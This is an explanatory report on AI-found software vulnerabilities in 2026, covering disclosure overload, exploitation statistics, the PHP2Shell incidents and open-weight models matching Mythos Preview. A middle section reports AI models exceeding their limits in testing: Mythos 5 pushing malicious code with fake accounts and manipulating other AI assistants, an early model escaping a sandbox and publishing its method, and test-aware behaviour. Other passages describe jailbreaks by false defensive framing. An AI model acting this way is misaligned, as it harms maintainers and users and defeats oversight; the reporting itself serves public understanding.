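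On 20 October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from 26 October, because an "avalanche" of reports had overloaded its main developers. He hoped that outsiders would help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a repaired version is out, a risk Stenberg acknowledges and accepts only for the less serious ones. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this, but the number of reports has already led one careful project to be more open about its flaws than it would like.

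Models can also write patches. Stenberg found that a few of the patches that came with his 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password company 1Password, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. They report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the models seldom repaired a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. The models often closed some of the routes to a flaw and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Such a patch is worse than a late one if it convinces people that they are safe. The test did not cover routine flaws or a Mythos model.

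OSS Scanner removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers by passing their job to the maintainers, who may be even busier. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need help. Stenberg, whose project is better organised than most, says he may withdraw from the service if the findings remain as trivial as the first 45.

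Waiting to report a flaw is also dangerous, because criminals with a good model can find it in the meantime. In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace until then. Since then, the number of unreported candidates has grown from about 21,000 to about 33,000, though many of them may be repeats or false positives. By September he had found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them anything.

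Companies that employ people to fix their own code have moved much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the help of Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these businesses fixing their own software, without having to go through volunteers and disclosure deadlines. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft said that its number of new patches would keep growing for some time. The Next Web reported in May that Oracle had switched from quarterly to monthly patches.

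Customers then have to install these patches, and a hospital may first have to check that an update won't disable its scanners. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and nobody knows how many users of those 680 projects have installed the 629 fixes.

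## Recorded attacks and incidents

In May Amodei warned of an enormous increase in vulnerabilities, breaches and ransomware losses. The number of known vulnerabilities has grown enormously. It is harder to tell whether attacks have also increased, and hackers were already using AI before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### A spying campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published five months before the Mythos announcement, describes an operation that Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group ran largely through Claude. A law firm's summary, Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, explains that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the attack as a security company's defensive testing. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large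 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls, so it had direct evidence that the hackers used AI. Most investigators of cyberattacks lack such evidence. Outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure, which measures the amount of work rather than the skill involved. Opus 4.6, a later model, almost never built an exploit by itself in Anthropic's tests, so the group probably relied mostly on weaknesses that people already knew how to exploit.

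The security company VULONE found a similar case in 2026. Its report *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who ran 66 AI-driven operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. If VULONE is right, one person can now work at a pace that would once have needed a team. But hackers were already using AI to run attacks in 2025, so a case like this doesn't show that they have a model as good as Mythos Preview.

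### Twice as many flaws, but how many attacks?

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that 2026 had more than 100,000 CVE records by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

The percentage is steady, but it applies to a much larger total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000, so a hospital's security staff would have twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with.

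VulnCheck's own counts point to a smaller rise, because the share was higher in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 newly exploited flaws for 2025, and *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows that the share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A rise from 884 to 1,400 would be nearly 60%.

Even the 1,400 is an estimate. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), published in July, counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of CVE records grew by 45%. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, VulnCheck would have had to record about 200 a month after June, compared with 83 a month before. That is possible, because roughly two-thirds of the year's CVE records appeared after June. But 1.4% is also the first-half figure, and Clubic may have been repeating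 it.

VulnCheck counts a flaw when evidence of an attack first appears, so many of the 495 were old flaws. How quickly attackers use new ones is a better test of whether the AI surge is helping them, and here Garrity's results are mixed:

- About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196).
- Attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 on or before the day the CVE record appeared, down from 29% in 2025. That works out at about 116 flaws, against an average of 128 per half-year in 2025.
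- The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

Attackers therefore seem to have become faster in general without exploiting more flaws in the first month. The period is also a poor test of Amodei's forecast because it includes less than three months after the April announcement, when few people outside Anthropic's chosen organisations had a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

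Garrity also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had discovered with AI and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. By then, he had traced 126 published CVE records to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had exploited one of those vulnerabilities. He concluded that AI's abilities in this area "have been overhyped relative to the evidence available today", though he called the impact "real but modest".

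His figures are good evidence that flaws found with AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who use AI themselves. A criminal who finds a zero-day with a model has every reason to keep it secret, so it would not be among the 1,061.

Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure how much harm each flaw does. The catalogue lists a flaw once whether attackers used it against one clinic or ten thousand, so the count could stay flat while ransomware losses soared. Testing Amodei's warning about breaches and financial damage requires figures on the number of victims and the money lost.

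### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October, security researchers reported two critical flaws in it after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. An attacker who exploited the flaws could run malicious code on a website's server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers planned to release the fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October and keep the details private until then, but word leaked. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a blog post named after the flaws' nickname, collects the dated reports. One of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that show what attackers are trying) recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days early. Amazon thought a real attacker was probably responsible, because the attempt came through an anonymising network, but it could not say how the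 attacker had learned of the flaws. About twelve hours before the fix, Amazon found sample attack code, and apparently several attackers targeted its decoys over the next six hours.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that another company's decoys caught an attempt on the evening of 20 October, about sixteen hours before the fix. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

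Most of this early evidence is of attempts rather than successful attacks. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a vulnerable server, so no attack on them could have succeeded, and Amazon did not know whether the attempts it saw would have worked on real systems. The first confirmed success that Tsai records was also against a decoy, but Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had set that one up with a version of PHP that really was vulnerable.

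By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The US government had added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and given federal agencies until that day to install the patches.

Six is very few for software that runs most of the web. One explanation, quoted by Tsai, is that the attack works on a quiet test machine but usually fails on a busy server, where other visitors' requests interfere with it. The security company Wiz had found no public exploit that worked on every server, although some of its partners had private ones that worked on a variety of targets. An attacker would therefore usually have to adapt the exploit to a particular product.

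Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) says that a suspected Chinese attacker used the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take complete control of 25 machines in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, all running one company's firewall software. Greig, who interviewed Dream's head of cyber research, puts the number at 24 firewalls and says that most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240. On 22 of the 24, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The attacker concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

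The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a break-in at a European government body. The attackers got password hashes and the secrets used to generate two-step login codes, and there were signs that they had used AI agents.

The security company Dream found the coding tool Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. The consistent layout and commenting style of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. But Dream had "no direct evidence" that the attacker used AI to write the exploit or the scripts, and it did not think the operation was fully autonomous. Dream sells an AI security product and used it in this research, so it benefits when people fear AI-assisted attacks.

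None of this is a confirmed case of attackers using AI to find a zero-day. The attempt on 17 October used flaws that had no public fix, but nobody has linked it to AI. The firewall attacks have some link to AI, but they came after the fix. Dream's timeline begins on 8 October, before the fix and Amazon's first sighting, but it describes that stage as setup, which may not have involved the PHP flaws.

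The firewall attacks are a better example of the danger of slow updates because, if Dream is right, the break-ins began within two or three days of the patch. The PHP episode shows how a defensive use of AI can go wrong. The researchers who audited PHP were helping to protect it, but once word of the flaws leaked, attackers could start work before any website owner had a patch to install.

### When the model attacked people itself

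In September Amodei warned about AI systems attacking without being asked. AISI had already seen a small example that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI was giving several models a capture-the-flag challenge when, on 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that in 10 of them a model had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

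AISI had created unusually permissive conditions. Its *Incident Report* explains that it gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not told the models what they were forbidden to do online. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. It adds that AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

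In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into helping. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the project's safety had depended on one person's judgment. If Ruth had been the target and had accepted such a change on a busy evening, thousands of clinics could have installed it with their next update.

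AISI then investigated why the model had done it. During the attack Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" and written that they were simulated, so it might have been mistaken. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. In the replays, the investigators edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model carry on in some replays and asked it about the maintainer in others.

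After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. The investigators then added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

A simple mistake can't explain those results. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", settling on whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the investigators found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. The investigators admit that they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and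 answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. They also lacked details of how Anthropic had trained it.

Researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model, oldest first | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
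| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The newer Claude models' low scores may overstate their improvement, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may behave differently in real use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the change. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

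GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but this is only limited reassurance because its main stated reason was practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 gave the same main reason in the runs where they did not attack. A more capable model might overcome those obstacles, and GPT-5.5's two successors did attack more often.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all earlier than AISI's test, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each time, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As in AISI's test, the models ran without their cyber safeguards. Gooding's *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 published malware on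 PyPI, a public library of Python software, and compromised a security company. Before the April launch, a tester had also asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted environment. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

These incidents support Amodei's claim that a model may attack strangers without being told to. They are much weaker evidence for a swarm that takes over the internet. In AISI's test, the investigators thought Mythos 5 was probably trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursuing its own purpose. The model also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

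### What attack records miss

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Few victims of an attack have records nearly this complete, and a clinic that keeps no logs might never learn that somebody had copied its patient list.

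Public counts of exploited flaws vary with who compiles them. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for the same period, compared with 82 on the US government's list. The lists use different sources and standards of evidence, so a rise in one may only mean that its compilers searched harder.

Garrity credits 79 organisations with the first report of an attack on at least one of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, but six of them made more than half of those first reports. A third of the flaws were in website management systems, mostly in WordPress add-ons, which several security companies watch closely. Probably nobody runs a decoy copy of Ruth's booking program, so an attack on it could easily go unrecorded.

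Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. At the median delay of 80 days, a flaw published on 1 October would not appear as exploited until 20 December. Most flaws catalogued in the autumn surge are therefore too recent for anyone to know how many will be exploited, and the exploited share for 2026 will probably rise as reports come in.

Even when investigators find an attack, they may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. An exploit works the same way whoever wrote it, and neat comments in a script prove little. VULONE's information about its operator came from a server left exposed on the internet, a mistake a more careful attacker would have avoided. Anthropic could identify the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its own service rather than an open-weight model that nobody could monitor.

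## How soon other developers matched Mythos

Two of Anthropic's founders gave different estimates of how long Mythos Preview would stay ahead. On 13 April 2026, a few days before the Financial Times published its interview with Amodei, Jack Clark told a conference that Mythos was "not a special model". According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he expected other companies to have equally capable models soon, and Chinese open-source models to match Mythos within a year and a half, by mid-October 2027. Amodei suspected that Chinese developers and open-source models would need only six to twelve months, until between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027. On 5 May he gave the same period as the deadline for fixing the flaws Mythos had found.

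On 10 April, three days before Clark spoke, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido suggested that Anthropic might have little or no lead. Nolan's *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026) reports that Eriksen called it naive to assume that others could not easily get similar results, "if not already, at least very soon". He added that smaller models needed a more skilled user and better tools to do so.

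Whether anyone has met these forecasts depends on what counts as matching Mythos. A rival model could match its overall scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. It could also match Mythos at building exploits, which is harder and matters more to a criminal. Or it could find as many real flaws for the same money, which would matter most to someone like Ruth.

### OpenAI's models

OpenAI caught up on some benchmarks within weeks. GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and Epoch AI notes that sceptics soon pointed out that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that, with both models' outer safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

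Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on exploits, however. On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Anthropic had reported 69% for Mythos Preview, but CAISI used its own version of the test.

The gap had probably closed, or nearly closed, by August. That month the Chinese company Z.ai published results showing GPT-5.6 Sol above 54.4% on ExploitBench. By the autumn GPT-6 Astra was scoring about twice as high as Mythos Preview on Irregular's long attack scenarios. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models took over the network in every completed run,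 while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects to test other companies' models later, so the result doesn't rank OpenAI against Anthropic.

Clark was therefore right about other companies. In May, Amodei guessed that the leading ones were one to three months behind. His estimate was right for puzzles and perhaps slightly too low for exploits.

### Open-weight models in June and July

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its hacking skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 was therefore far behind Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.6 had almost never built an exploit by itself in Anthropic's tests.

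AISI reached a similar conclusion about short puzzles. On simulated networks, it found that GLM-5.2 was only as good as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the April 2026 jump, and AISI cautioned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce that jump.

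Another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first without its weights. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with three for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. That difference could be chance with only ten attempts, but Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average (17 compared with 22).

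The two models differed much more on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, according to CAISI, whereas Mythos Preview had built 21 in Anthropic's run. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's long attack scenarios, but that it solved none of the challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real products. Irregular thought the model knew enough about security but was unreliable over long tasks.

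So in July, three months after the interview, no open-weight model in these tests was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April. By this measure, a Chinese open-weight model had caught up two months before Amodei's window opened. But Mythos 5 had barely improved on Mythos Preview's score, so CyberGym may be near its limit, which would make similar scores weaker evidence of similar ability.

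The ExploitBench scores are more informative.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench milestones reached | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But Z.ai said the model had more than doubled its predecessor's score. That is consistent with CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2, which suggests that the two versions of the test give similar results. If they do, GLM-5.3 was about three percentage points behind Mythos Preview. The percentage can still overstate a model's ability, since Kimi K3 got 32% without completing a single exploit.

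On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic has some interest in this conclusion, because it makes the company's April warning look correct and a cheaper competitor look dangerous. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, used the weaker word "nears", which fits the ExploitBench figures better.

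GLM-5.3 looks less advanced on Epoch AI's combined index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The index covers many kinds of test, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. The model may be close to Mythos Preview at exploits but well behind it at other parts of an attack. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

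The most worrying evidence comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), for which Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with only the information available on the day of each release. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it.

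GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. GLM-5.3 had to get past Firefox's protections, whereas Anthropic's own Firefox test in April had left out the browser's sandbox. Against the most recent versions, it combined a flaw from the published fixes with an unpublished one. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

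Epoch spent around $100,000 trying the same approach against Chrome, without success. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better prompt or a stronger open model might succeed. They spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a hacker starting from scratch would pay more than $1,000 for the first attack.

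This evidence is not decisive, because no independent test here compares GLM-5.3 directly with the April version of Mythos Preview at building exploits. Amodei's forecast came true early on benchmarks for triggering known flaws. GLM-5.3 was close enough at building exploits by August that his estimate of six months looks too long, and Clark's estimate of a year and a half even more so. If a stricter comparison finds that GLM-5.3 falls short, Amodei's forecast would still be correct if Chinese developers match the April version by April 2027.

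### The cost of finding flaws

It is harder to say whether anyone has matched Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws for the same amount of money. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about forty years old. SC Media reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, while Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes more than a thousand as critical or high. The difference matters because a medium-severity flaw may do little harm. Z.ai worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies on the search, which makes the number of flaws more credible but leaves the cost of the search unclear.

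Open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a puzzle and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on puzzles that both models solved every time. On the puzzles that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model, shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost 28 cents and Opus cost $12.50. These figures are based on advertised prices and puzzles with a known answer, so they may not apply to a search of Ruth's program, where nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

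In June two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In CAISI's tests, however, GLM-5.2 was far behind at developing exploits. This supports the idea that a rival can catch up at finding flaws before it catches up at exploiting them. None of these comparisons gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview the same unexamined code and the same budget, as a proper test would.

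Turning a published fix into an exploit appears to cost a similar amount with Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview built an exploit from older Linux flaws in less than a day for under $2,000, and GLM-5.3 needed about $1,000 for each Firefox version. The targets were too different to show which model is better value, but a small criminal gang could afford either.

### How Chinese developers closed the gap

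Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements rather than explicit training. Z.ai trained for the skill directly by having GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, Axios reports. A developer that knows a skill is possible can aim for it, and may not need the most capable general model to achieve it. That would explain why GLM-5.3 came so close on exploits while trailing on other benchmarks.

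Amodei emphasises a different shortcut, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He argues that it lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would allow, and can bring them to within a few months of American ones. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven. If distillation explains much of the progress, selling access to a model also helps rivals copy it, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public may have delayed them a little.

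### The deadline for repairs

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos, the time for repairs was much shorter than Amodei said in May. Z.ai announced the model a little over three months after his speech and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. By early November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Amodei said in May that the world could end up better off than before if it fixed existing bugs and used models like Mythos to write safer code, because "there's only so many bugs to find" (quoted by PYMNTS). Firefox is a good test of this. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release with help from Mythos Preview, which must have made the browser safer, but GLM-5.3 still broke into six versions of it that autumn.

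The work of repairing flaws also has no end date, although the deadline treats them as a fixed stock that can be cleared. Every future fix will show attackers where to look until users have installed it, as the fixes did in the Firefox experiment. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, and Ament and colleagues warn that even this may be too slow. They recommend keeping security fixes private until release, which is awkward for open-source projects that work entirely in public.

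### Why open weights change the risk

A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban a customer, improve a filter that has failed or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the model's weights.

Z.ai tried to reduce the danger by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing and giving selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The company also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. But screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai or a cooperative host runs. A criminal who runs the model on their own machine faces only the refusal training, and can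 often undo it easily.

Most attackers wouldn't need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Epoch's researchers described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company hosting the model. CAISI had noticed the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit in a technical test, so its refusals offered little protection against users who hid their intentions.

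Moonshot tried to keep dangerous hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October, by removing cyber-related material from the training data while keeping general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The frontier had moved well past Mythos Preview by then, so a model could match Mythos Preview without extending it. And if hacking skill comes largely from general coding ability, as Anthropic believes, removing the cyber data may weaken that skill without eliminating it. Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark results suggested the new Kimi might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

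Government restrictions can also come too late. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover open weights, they could prevent a future release, but people would still have their existing copies of GLM-5.3.

### The July dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 set off a political argument in the United States before anyone had tested it thoroughly. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and reports said officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed later, after initially holding back, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight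 AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

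Amodei's greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, a risk that did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* gives the usual replies that chip controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique.

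The statement is consistent with what he said in April and May, when he called Chinese open models a danger but did not ask for a ban on them. Compulsory testing could still have a similar effect to a ban on the strongest models if it showed that no safeguard remains effective once the weights are public.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to reach everyone. The example applies less well to software, because a maintainer can sometimes write a patch in a day.

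Defenders have practical reasons to want these open models. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers without sending private code to anyone, and Moonshot argues that this will help people check neglected old systems. Z.ai, which speaks of an "open shield", offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

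Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further, saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on speed, although Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. With GLM-5.3, Ruth could search her booking program for flaws, paying only for the computing, and fix what she found. An attacker could use the same model to turn her published fix into an exploit that evening, and a clinic that leaves its updates until the summer would still be running the old version.

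## Who was given access to Mythos, and when

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls this a "window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached malicious users.

The value of such a head start depends on who gets it. A larger group can repair more software but is harder to police. Anthropic began with companies whose software nearly everyone uses. That makes sense, because a patch from Apple or Microsoft protects customers who install it in any country, even one where nobody can use Mythos. Those patches don't fix Ruth's booking program, which none of those companies maintains.

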